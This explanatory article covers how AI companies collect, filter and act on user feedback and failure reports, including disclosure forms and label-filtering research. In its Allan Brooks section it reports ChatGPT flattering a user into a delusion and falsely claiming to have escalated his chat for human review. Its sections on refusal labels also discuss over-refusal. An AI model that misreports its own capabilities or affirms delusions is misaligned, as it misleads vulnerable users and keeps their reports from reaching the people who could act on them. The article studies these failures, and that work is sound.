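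The estimates in the last row are uncertain. Two reports in a week are consistent with a long-run weekly average of about 0.24 to 7.2, so the number of people affected could be between 240 and 7,200. Nobody knows the true reporting rate either, or how many annoyances are as bad as one stroke. But the medicine still comes first if only 240 people are affected, if the harm to each is 100 points, or if 1% of them report it. It drops to last place only if at least two of these are true.

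A team can avoid most of this guesswork by reading every report of possible serious harm, however few there are, and using counts only to order the rest. Software that sorts reports by severity will miss some serious ones, so reviewers should also read a random sample of the reports it ranked low. Where privacy rules allow, engineers can often measure directly how widespread a fault is, for example by searching stored conversations for other people who asked about the same medicine.

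### Reproducing the failure and passing it on

To reproduce a failure, the reviewer restores the conditions in which it occurred, including the model version, its instructions, any stored memories and the earlier part of the conversation. Outputs vary from run to run, so the failure may still not recur, and a few attempts without it are a poor reason to dismiss a serious report. If the assistant gives the wrong answer one time in ten, there is about a 12% chance that twenty attempts will all look fine. The reviewer needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, and 299 if it occurs one time in a hundred.

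Some failures are hard to reproduce. The company may have replaced the version of the model that failed since the complaint. Other failures develop over a long conversation and won't appear when someone repeats only the last question in a new chat. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can weaken during long chats.

Finally, the reviewer has to pass the confirmed failure to people who can fix it. Customer-support staff can explain a setting or refund a payment, but they can't retrain a model. They may also answer the customer and close the case without anyone examining the fault.

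### Allan Brooks's report

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness. The conversation lasted 300 hours and exceeded a million words. After about three weeks, Brooks escaped the delusion with help from Google's Gemini, a rival chatbot. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, including as a safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

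Brooks first tried to report the problem through ChatGPT. He wrote that someone needed to tell OpenAI immediately, and ChatGPT answered that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks asked whether that was true, it said his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also raised one manually. A few hours later it told him the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

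ChatGPT could not start a human review or detect whether an automatic system had flagged the conversation. Its claims to the contrary were so insistent that Adler, who knew how these systems worked, asked OpenAI whether it had added the ability to start a review, and the company confirmed that it hadn't. Such false assurances can prevent a report from being sent, because a user who believes the company already has the complaint has no reason to send another. Adler also mentions a distressed user who died in April 2025 and had believed he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT.

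Brooks was sceptical and wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described severe psychological effects, warned that others might be harmed, and offered full transcripts. He also described how ChatGPT had encouraged him to build science-fiction weapons, such as a tractor beam, and had told him to alert the US National Security Agency to security flaws. After some automated messages, he received a personal reply with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored.

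Brooks wrote back that this was a serious report of psychological harm and asked support to pass it to the company's Trust & Safety or legal team. In its second reply, support made general remarks about hallucination, where models make things up, and suggested giving any problematic answer a thumbs-down. Brooks then sent more detail, including files of excerpts, and OpenAI again didn't engage with it. Adler saw only the correspondence, so somebody may have forwarded the report internally without telling Brooks, but nothing in the replies suggests it.

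The report contained almost everything needed for intake. Brooks had the conversation, described the harm, gave specific examples and named the teams that should see it. Few users can provide this much, so asking for better reports wouldn't have solved this problem. Support treated his warning about the model as one customer's difficulty with the settings and directed him to the thumbs-down button, which would have conveyed far less than his email.

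Software might have detected the problem without a report. Working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI had published classifiers (programs that label text) to detect behaviour that can reinforce delusions. Adler ran them on the transcript, and Futurism reports that they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. Adler told Nolan that this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI hadn't said whether it ran the classifiers on live conversations.

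High scores in one disastrous conversation don't show how well the classifiers would work across the whole product. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them, reviewers would face 800,000 false alarms a week. Automatic flags therefore need ranking too, for example by how long the pattern has lasted or whether the user has also written to support. Both signals would have moved Brooks's conversation up the list.

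OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved the model's responses to distress and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions. Adler recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and testing whether it describes them honestly. He also wants suitably staffed support teams, though he accepts that OpenAI receives an enormous number of messages and that many support workers aren't equipped to help people in crisis.

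### Who reads the conversations

OpenAI says that automated systems and a trained team of experts review users' reports of problematic content in ChatGPT. In a statement about its legal dispute with the New York Times over user data, the company described plans for systems that would detect safety problems automatically and send only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, to a small group of human reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the few people who search millions of ChatGPT messages for disturbing content can't keep up.

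*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. Their work includes training the model to be less sycophantic and not to describe itself in human terms. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

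These contractors produce training material, and a person who grades a reply for flattery isn't necessarily responsible for the user who received it. A contractor who found a conversation like Brooks's could mark the replies as poor, which might improve a later model. To help Brooks, the contractor would also need a way to alert a safety team, and that team would need a way to identify him, which is harder when usernames have been removed.

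Some people report failures to groups outside the company that made the AI. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by The Observer, describes a British sign-maker whose doctors now believe he had a psychotic episode as a result of long conversations with xAI's chatbot, Grok. It took months for anyone to make the connection. He later read about The Human Line, a support group that has collected 376 self-reported psychiatric emergencies involving chatbots from all the leading makers. The collection can't show how common these emergencies are, because people join the group after hearing about the problem, but it can reveal a pattern across several companies' products that no single company would see in its own reports.

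### Standard forms and disclosure channels

Software security has had organised channels for receiving outside reports for about three decades. A researcher who finds a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker could exploit, reports it privately so that the maker can repair it before the details become public. Many companies pay for such reports through bug bounty programmes. AI companies have borrowed these arrangements, which suit security problems better than cases like Brooks's, where there was no attack.

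*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by several of the researchers who later built FLARE-AI, proposed extending the system to general-purpose AI. It called for standard flaw reports, broad company disclosure programmes that legally protect researchers acting in good faith, and shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone affected. It counted unsafe or otherwise undesirable behaviour as a flaw even if nobody had yet exploited it or been harmed.

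The FLARE-AI survey shows how far existing channels were from that proposal. The table lists some of the systems the survey compared, with FLARE-AI in the last row.

| Channel | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Allows anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
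| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI's content report form | Safety incidents in its own systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, a security database | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

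Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know these channels existed or which one to use for a particular flaw. The boundaries between channels can be confusing. Google's programme, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three, and directs reports of harmful content elsewhere. The survey also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same trick might work on several companies' models. A researcher who wants to warn all of them has to fill in a separate form for each.

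Long forms help the people who receive reports but discourage others from sending them. FLARE-AI, which is unrelated to the FLARE knowledge store described earlier, tries to reduce this conflict by first asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs the person to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the material, since even possessing it may be illegal. Otherwise the person fills in six required fields, adds as much detail as they like, and can send the same report to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once.

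The first question would have helped with Brooks's report, because answering yes would have marked it as an incident that had already harmed someone. But a form can't make the recipient act, and OpenAI already had one for safety incidents when Brooks wrote to support.

By mid-2026 FLARE-AI was a public demonstration, and several organisations had committed to receiving its reports. Consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations had shaped the system, and security researchers had tried early versions by reporting real flaws. Nobody had yet measured whether it increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. The European Union's AI Act will require incident reports for high-risk systems, but FLARE-AI doesn't produce the forms regulators need.

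### Complaints inside the conversation

When Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know, his message was also implicit feedback. ChatGPT couldn't forward it, but a program that searched stored conversations for complaints could have found it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, divided such messages into five categories:

- **Repeating or rephrasing:** the user asks for the same thing again in other words.
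- **Pointing out an error with a correction:** for example, "No, I wanted…" followed by what was missing.
- **Pointing out an error without a correction:** for example, "That's incorrect."
- **Asking for clarification:** the user requests something the answer should already have included.
- **Positive feedback:** the user thanks the model or confirms that it did well.

One of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection in which people mostly tried out and compared chatbots. Excluding non-English and offensive conversations left 223, of which 77 contained a total of 101 instances of feedback. Only 9 instances were positive, while 37 were repeated or rephrased requests. Users usually have more reason to correct a chatbot than to thank it, because a correction may get them a better answer.

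A language model then searched the same conversations and marked 134 passages as feedback. Of these, 58 were correct, giving a precision of 43% and a recall of about 58%. The model never mislabeled praise as criticism or criticism as praise, but it often put criticism in the wrong category. Many of its false alarms were debatable. In one, a chatbot described how it worked, and the user asked whether they could run it on their own computer. The model labeled this as a complaint that the answer was incomplete, but the researcher considered it a new question.

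Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, whose users received free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement on whether a message contained feedback was 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No detector can be right every time if careful readers disagree this often.

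GPT-4o-mini recognised 69% of feedback cases when given three-message excerpts that always ended in feedback, but only 36% in whole conversations. With the older instructions from the 2024 study, its precision on whole conversations rose from 61% to 76%, but its recall fell to 27%. A company could reasonably use the newer instructions to search for warnings and the older ones to collect training data.

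Estimates of how often users' messages contain feedback vary widely. In the WildChat conversations, Liu and colleagues found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection and found that about 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Liu's sample was small, but the estimates probably differ mainly because the studies defined feedback differently. Liu and colleagues counted a request for more detail as negative feedback, while Peng and colleagues looked for explicit approval or disapproval. A company's reported rate of negative feedback could therefore fall just because the company changed its definition.

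### Misleading praise and complaints

Praise can be a sign that something went wrong, and its meaning can differ between products. Liu and colleagues compared prompts whose answers drew praise, prompts whose answers drew criticism, and prompts chosen at random. In both the LMSYS and WildChat collections, the prompts behind praise were slightly more toxic on average, because users tended to praise the model for answering requests it should have refused. These prompts were the worst written of the three groups in LMSYS but the best written in WildChat, perhaps because WildChat users were thanking the model for good answers to difficult, specific questions.

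Complaints are more informative, but they don't always make good training material. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts that had drawn complaints, either from scratch or after being shown the complaint. They trained two small open models on these answers and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer, harder questions from WildBench. The table shows the results for one of these models, Vicuna-7B, when trained on data from WildChat. Higher scores are better.

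| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Original answers, with praised ones encouraged and criticised ones discouraged | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint gave the best result on the short questions but the worst on the hard ones, where the model scored lower than before training. Simply encouraging praised answers and discouraging criticised ones barely helped on the short questions and lowered scores on the hard ones. On WildBench, random prompts worked best, so most of the benefit there came from imitating a stronger model rather than from the feedback. This may be because WildBench requests are already clear and detailed, and a model trained to guess what users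 left unsaid follows such instructions less closely.

The experiment shows that finding a genuine complaint and knowing how to train on it are separate problems. A user who asks for labels on a chart has said what they were missing, but a model that learns to label every chart may annoy the next user. The experiment doesn't show that complaints are useless for training, because the models were small and the original conversations came from much weaker systems than those of 2026.

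Peng and colleagues tried to remove misleading feedback before training. They used a model, gpt-oss-120b, to sort follow-up messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, with instructions to choose the neutral level unless there was strong evidence for another. To make up for the shortage of praise, they relabelled some neutral messages as positive if they were close in time and meaning to a message expressing approval. This added about 12,310 positive examples. They checked 20 cases and found that 90% supported this approach.

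Peng and colleagues also found that users complained when the model had correctly refused a sensitive request. The same model checked whether each complaint followed a justified refusal, which changed about 572 labels. After removing the remaining neutral messages, they had 186,000 examples, so the correction affected only 0.3% of them. On several benchmarks, the reward model they trained on these examples matched or beat models trained on purpose-made comparisons.

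The 572 corrections raised the score of the smaller version of the reward model from 28.5% to 90.4% on test questions where the right choice was to refuse. Refusals are rare in these conversations (Liu and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of WildChat answers), so a few hundred wrong labels can make up much of what the model learns about refusing. But the corrections also made the model more inclined to favour unjustified refusals. On harmless questions where the right choice was to help, its score fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

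A complaint about a refusal may be justified. If a chatbot refuses to tell a nurse the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller, the nurse is right to complain, but an overcautious model sorting the reports might dismiss the complaint. A company can keep complaints about refusals out of the training data and still send a sample to human reviewers, who may find that the chatbot should have answered.

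The method also has a weakness in long conversations. Peng and colleagues count relevant follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction, which is reasonable when someone is learning to cook or write code. But Brooks spent three weeks asking ChatGPT more about his supposed discoveries, and a pipeline using this rule would probably have classified many of the replies that reinforced his delusion as good.

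## How filters decide which feedback to trust

A company can't check every report before training on it, so a filter has to estimate which reports are right. Xu and colleagues found that crowdworkers often disagreed with users' complaints in conversations with BlenderBot 3, and that the rate of disagreement varied with the reason the user gave.

| What the user did | Bot messages | Share that crowdworkers judged bad |
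|---|---|---|
| Liked the message | 51,338 | 10% |
| Gave no feedback | 2,637,942 | 18% |
| Disliked it for an "other" reason | 5,195 | 30% |
| Marked it nonsensical | 26,747 | 47% |
| Marked it inappropriate | 2,272 | 54% |
| Marked it off topic | 21,584 | 62% |

Crowdworkers agreed with about 51% of the complaints, when each group is weighted by its number of messages. A message is therefore about three times as likely to be bad if it drew a complaint, which makes complaints useful as warnings. If the crowdworkers were right, complaints used as training labels would be wrong about half the time.

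The crowdworkers may have been wrong, because they didn't know what each user had wanted. Xu and colleagues take the high rates of disagreement as a sign that people find such replies hard to judge. In the hydralazine example, three crowdworkers without medical training would probably approve the answer about the wrong drug, and the pharmacist would be recorded as mistaken.

Measuring how often feedback is wrong requires questions with known answers. In *Federated Learning with Noisy User Feedback*, Sharma, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2022) had a weak classifier label phrases from film reviews as positive or negative and sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They then asked paid workers, all with good records on at least 5,000 earlier tasks, whether each label was right. The workers' feedback was wrong 27% of the time on the reviews and 34% on the posts, where topics such as cars and motorcycles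 overlap.

Sharma and colleagues describe each person by their chance of approving a correct output and their chance of rejecting an incorrect one. Some workers approved almost everything, and others rejected almost everything. A single accuracy figure can hide these tendencies. If a model is right 90% of the time, a user who approves every answer judges 90% of them correctly but never reports a fault.

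Users may also object to being contradicted more than to being misinformed. According to *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), when an assistant disagreed with real users, they pushed back 23.8% of the time if a judging model rated the assistant wrong and 19.3% if it rated the assistant right. With a different judge, on 150 such cases, the rates were 27% and 14%. A model simulating users pushed back 48.8% of the time when the assistant was wrong and 21.1% when it was right. Complaints from simulated users are thus more informative than real ones, so a filter that works well on simulated users may do worse after release.

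### Judging each report on its own

The clearest comparison of filters is *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a Meta study from the BlenderBot project. The task was to train a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones when some of the users labelling them were careless or malicious. The models were small by today's standards, but the methods are general.

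The simplest filters, called per-example filters, check one label at a time. Since nobody knows the right answers, the filter compares each label with a model's prediction. A model tends to reproduce the labels it was trained on, including the wrong ones, so the prediction has to come from a model that wasn't trained on that label. Developers can get such predictions through cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train a model on nine of them and use it to predict the labels in the tenth, then repeat this until the labels in every part have been predicted.

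A filter can treat a label that conflicts with the classifier's prediction in several ways. Per-example removal drops the message along with its label. Label flipping keeps the message but replaces the user's label with the opposite one. This saves data, but it turns a correct label into a false one whenever the classifier is wrong. Soft bootstrapping, an older method, keeps every message and trains the classifier towards a weighted average of the user's label and the classifier's own current prediction. For example, if a user marks a message safe but the classifier gives it a 70% chance of being unsafe, a weight of 0.8 on the user's label makes the training target a 14% chance of being unsafe.

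### Judging the user as well

Per-user filters also use each user's labeling record. This can help separate careful users from trolls, who give false labels on purpose. Suppose the prediction model is right 80% of the time, careful users always label correctly, and trolls label falsely 80% of the time. A per-example filter that drops every label that disagrees with the model would then remove 20% of the careful users' labels and 68% of the trolls'. But if each user has given ten labels, a per-user filter that drops everyone who disagrees with the model on at least five of them would remove 94% of the trolls and only 3% of the careful users.

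Per-user removal discards all of a user's feedback once their rate of disagreement passes a chosen threshold. This also throws out correct labels from users who troll only some of the time. Ju and colleagues therefore tried a combined filter, which removes the worst users entirely and then applies per-example removal to everyone else. Because the second step catches individual bad labels, the threshold for banning a user can be higher.

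Their third per-user method makes no all-or-nothing decision about anyone. It gives each label x a score:

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(the user's other labels)

Here f(x) is the probability that the cross-validation model assigns to the label the user chose, and g is the average of f over the same user's other labels. The filter drops labels that score below a threshold. The developer sets α between 0 and 1. At 1, the score depends only on f and the method becomes a per-example filter, while at 0 it depends only on g.

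Suppose a user marks a message safe, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.4. A per-example filter would drop the label because "unsafe" has a higher probability. A filter that also uses the average for the user's other labels, with α and the threshold both set to 0.5, would keep it if that average is 0.9, since the score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. If the average is only 0.2, the score falls to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 and the filter drops the label.

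### SafetyMix

To compare these methods, Ju and colleagues built a benchmark called SafetyMix from 30,000 messages that crowdworkers had written and labelled. Half were ordinary, and half were deliberately difficult, such as insults without any rude words. For each experiment, the researchers divided 200 of the messages among simulated users, about ten each, and made half of these users trolls of one type. They then trained a classifier on the filtered labels and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. The error rate gives safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so random guessing would have an error rate of 50%. The last column shows the results when the researchers, who knew which users were trolls, removed the troll data themselves.

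| Unreliable half of the users | No filter | Label flipping | Per-example removal | Soft bootstrapping | Per-user removal | Combined filter | Soft per-user score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all users reliable) | 4% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Mislabel ordinary messages 80% of the time | 31% | 23% | 19% | 24% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Mislabel difficult messages 80% of the time | 29% | 20% | 18% | 28% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
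| Mark everything safe | 21% | 18% | 20% | 16% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 17% | 21% | 19% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Add random labels | 16% | 11% | 8% | 19% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Send only subtle unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 29% | 31% | 21% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined filter cut the error rate from 31% to 12%, close to the 8% that perfect removal achieved. It was the best filter, or tied for best, against five of the six types of troll. It caught 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of what it removed was troll material, so it also discarded a lot of good data. That loss is acceptable when preparing a training set but not when searching feedback for warnings.

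No filter beat ordinary training in the last row, and most made the result worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem may be that the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of these subtle messages, so the false label looked normal. Per-user removal caught 63% of the culprits' messages without removing anyone else's, yet it produced the highest error rate in the table, and it is unclear why. Users who coax a chatbot past its safety rules and then praise it behave in much the same way, so the pattern also matters outside the benchmark.

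The researchers also tried two of the methods on conversations from the BlenderBot 3 deployment. Crowdworkers judged 527 messages written by users, and the filters used an existing safety classifier to try to identify the poor ones. The soft per-user score did better than the per-example filter for various values of α, which supports the idea that bad behaviour is concentrated among particular users. However, the test covered rude or nonsensical messages rather than false ratings, so it doesn't show that a per-user filter can find users whose ratings are wrong.

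People who misbehave in conversation may still rate honestly. In conversations that Xu and colleagues classed as adversarial, crowdworkers agreed with 81% of the likes, compared with 92% in standard conversations, and their agreement with "inappropriate" reports was only slightly lower. A filter that ignored everyone who had insulted the bot would therefore discard many sound reports. Xu and colleagues instead applied per-user removal to the ratings themselves, which slightly improved their reward model.

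### Estimating reliability without knowing the answers

More recent methods try to infer how reliable users are from the pattern of their choices. Some products occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with models of different strength. A user who reads carefully should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while a user who clicks at random will choose it half the time.

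Suppose careful users prefer the stronger model with probability μ. A user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, then chooses it with probability 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2). If μ is 0.74, a user who chooses the stronger model 74% of the time has an attentiveness of 1, one who chooses it 62% of the time has 0.5, and one who chooses it 50% of the time has 0. Estimating attentiveness this way doesn't require reading the answers, but it does require a long record of choices. After 50 choices, the estimate for the user at 62% still has a standard error of about 0.29, so the true attentiveness could easily be 0.25 or 0.75.

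Cai and Li simulated 400 users and trained a model on the choices of the most attentive 80%. The resulting model's answers beat the original's 64% of the time, compared with 60% when they trained on everyone's choices. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference, because careful and careless users looked alike. The simulated users either chose correctly according to a scoring model or picked at random, so none held sincere but mistaken views.

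When several people judge the same pair of answers, their disagreements can also help show which feedback to trust. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between estimating which answer is probably preferred, given how reliable each person seems, and estimating how reliable each person is, given those preferences. This method suits paid annotation better than ordinary use, where usually only one person sees a given answer.

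*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead assigns each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 leaves the comparison unchanged, 0.5 makes it uninformative, and anything lower reverses it, so training treats the rejected answer as the better one. The data alone can't determine so many weights, so the method has to assume that most comparisons are reliable and correct "the minority that does not fit". Among the fifty hydralazine ratings, that minority is the four negative ones, including the pharmacist's.

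It is also unclear how much such weights help when most raters are sincere. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) tested more than ten signs of reliability on six collections of preferences, including the rater's command of English, consistency and fatigue. Weighting comparisons by the best of these signs had an effect on prediction error statistically equivalent to zero on four of the collections, and made predictions worse on the other two. SafetyMix may have shown large gains because half of its users were trolls. When raters disagree because they want different things, few of the labels may be bad.

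### Correct reports that look wrong

Most of these filters measure trust by how well a report agrees with a model or with other users. The main objection is that this measure can't distinguish a mistaken report from the most valuable kind, which reveals something that both the model and other users got wrong.

Suppose the assistant's maker filters the hydralazine ratings with the soft per-user score. The prediction model was trained on similar data to the assistant and makes the same mistake, so it assigns the pharmacist's "inaccurate" label a probability of only 0.05. Even if it assigns the pharmacist's other labels an average probability of 0.9, the score is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.475, just below a threshold of 0.5, and the filter drops the report. The filter keeps the 46 approving ratings because they match the model's predictions.

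The pharmacist's record probably wouldn't be that good, either, because many people give feedback only when something is wrong. Suppose the pharmacist has reported ten real drug errors, and the prediction model makes the same errors. The model would disagree with all ten reports, so a per-user filter would discard them and ignore the eleventh. The earlier calculation, in which the filter removed only 3% of careful users, assumed that the model's mistakes fall on users at random. That assumption fails for specialists because they keep asking about the same subject, and the model may be weak in it. Cai and Li's proposed method has a similar weakness, because a specialist who rightly prefers the weaker model's answers in one field would look inattentive. They discuss grouping users with similar questions as a partial remedy.

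*Some people aren't worth listening to* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2020), a paper by researchers at the bank JPMorgan, shows this kind of error compounding. A classifier sorted emails or news articles, and simulated users corrected its labels. The classifier gave each user a trust score, equal to the share of that user's labels that matched its own, and then retrained only on labels from trusted users.

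With four reliable users and one who consistently confused certain categories, ignoring users with below-average scores worked well on the news articles. On the emails, it occasionally did worse than trusting everyone. The researchers believe the classifier's early mistakes made it disagree with reliable users, whose scores then fell below the average. The classifier stopped learning from these users, so it had less chance to correct its mistakes and could keep ignoring them in all later rounds. In separate experiments with users who answered at random, trusting everyone for the first three rounds gave better results.

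*SURF* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2020), by the same team, describes the general problem that a poor classifier may lead its developers to reject all user feedback as false when the users are rightly correcting it. The SURF algorithm therefore treats the classifier as one more fallible user instead of as the standard. It starts with a guess at the true labels and uses it to estimate how often each user, and the classifier, mistakes one category for another. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the results settle.

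Users who don't correct a label may agree with it, or they may just be busy, so SURF also estimates how often each user is busy. If someone stays silent even about labels that are probably wrong, the algorithm ignores that person's silence.

Lockhart and colleagues tested SURF on images of handwritten digits with 15 simulated users. In one setting, the classifier was wrong 75% of the time, and users left 30% of its labels unanswered and were wrong about half of the rest. SURF recovered nearly all the true labels, while the standard algorithm it extends recovered 81%. SURF could do this because the users' errors were systematic, such as regularly reporting one digit as another, so it could learn to undo them. It did badly when the classifier was fairly good and the users were very poor. With a classifier that was wrong 25% of the time and users who were never too busy to respond but were wrong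 75% of the time, SURF recovered only 58% of the true labels, while the standard algorithm recovered them all.

SURF would help a company whose users know better than its model. It wouldn't save the pharmacist's report, because most of the users share the model's error. If each of the fifty raters were independently right 60% of the time, a vote of 46 to 4 would mean odds of about 25 million to one that the answer was correct. But the 46 approvals all have the same cause, so they are much weaker evidence than that.

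A more capable judge doesn't fully remove the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected cases in which a model repaired a faulty answer only when given user feedback. A judging model then compared the attempts made with and without feedback. When the stronger of their two models had made the repairs, the judge preferred the correct answer in only 55% of cases with planted errors, and in 34% with feedback from real conversations. In the rest it chose the faulty answer or called a tie. The researchers found that the judge favoured changes in style over corrections of substance.

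Their next experiment, in which the stronger model judged repairs made by the weaker one, helps to explain this. The stronger model recognised the correct answer 88% of the time when it could have fixed the error without help, but only 72% when it would have needed feedback. The judge is therefore least accurate on the errors for which the company most needs user feedback. The figure for real conversations is less certain than the others because people agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether those faults had been repaired.

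A better-informed judge helps. On errors that the weaker model couldn't fix alone, a much stronger judge was correct about 81% of the time, compared with 68% when the weaker model judged itself. A company with a small model can use a larger one as its filter, but the maker of the strongest model doesn't have that option.

### Keeping reports that the filter would reject

One remedy is to have an expert check reports against a source other than the model, as the reviewer in the hydralazine example did with a drug reference. Experts are too expensive to read every report, so the company has to choose which ones to send them, and the soft per-user score can help. When the model assigns a low probability to a report from a user with a good record, the user has either made a rare mistake or found something the model gets wrong. Experts should review such reports first, even though the low probability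 counts against using them as training data.

The company can also judge users by how they rate items with known answers. When Ju and colleagues collected crowdworkers' judgements, they slipped one such conversation into each assignment and discarded all the work of anyone who got it wrong. As Cai and Li point out, this doesn't suit ordinary feedback, since the company doesn't choose what users ask and can't require them to rate test items. But it can use the reports that its reviewers have already checked. If they confirm three of the pharmacist's reports about medicines, the next one deserves attention whatever the model predicts. This record should count only for reports on the same subject, because knowing about medicines doesn't make someone a good judge of legal advice. The method also can't help with first-time reporters, who have no record.

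The most direct solution is to use separate filters for warnings and training. The training filter can be strict and exclude the pharmacist's report until someone confirms it. The warning filter should remove only clearly useless reports, such as spam and duplicates, and shouldn't count disagreement with the model against a report. Once a reviewer confirms the hydralazine report, the company also needs to add the corrected example to the training set and remove the 46 approving ratings that the strict filter let through.

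Separate filters cost more, and the lenient one will pass along many false alarms, which reviewers can rank by severity. Reviewers should also sample the reports that the training filter discards. If experts find that many of the rejected reports about medicines were correct, the filter's model is unreliable on medicines, and the assistant may be too.

### Waiting for more evidence

A company can also wait for several reports to agree before changing anything. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for guardrails, programs that allow or refuse an AI agent's actions. A guardrail might have to decide whether an agent may send a client's details to a colleague. The right answer often depends on an organisation's own rules, so the guardrail has to learn from users who report its mistakes.

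LiSA adds short written policies to the guardrail's instructions instead of retraining it. Another model writes these policies from the reports, such as one that allows even professionals in confidential roles to share public information. Because the system can reuse a policy whenever a new case resembles it, a bad one could affect many later decisions. To prevent this, LiSA counts how many cases support each broad policy and how many contradict it, and uses the policy only when there is enough evidence.

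A policy with one supporting case and no contradictions has a success rate of 100%, so the success rate alone can't show whether a policy is reliable. LiSA starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely to be the policy's true reliability. After s supporting cases and c contradictions, the probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + c. LiSA then requires at least a 95% probability that the true reliability is 0.55 or higher.

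With no contradictions, the point is the (s + 1)th root of 0.05, where s is the number of supporting cases. It is 0.22 after one case, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five, so a policy takes effect after about five reports that agree. With one contradiction, the policy needs about seven supporting cases, and with two it needs about nine.

LiSA makes an exception for borderline situations. If similar cases have received opposite corrections, it writes narrower rules for them and shows these to the guardrail immediately, along with the counts for and against. Delaying these rules would hide the cases that show where a broad policy stops applying. In tests with accurate reports, the local rules contributed more to performance than the evidence requirement did.

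Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three sets of privacy and safety decisions. Each day the guardrail handled 50 or 60 cases and received corrections only for the ones it got wrong. In some runs, the researchers reversed 10% or 20% of the corrections at random. The table shows the final macro-F1 averaged over the three sets. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

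| Method | Accurate reports | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail without any learning | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Retrieving similar past cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad policies without an evidence requirement (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

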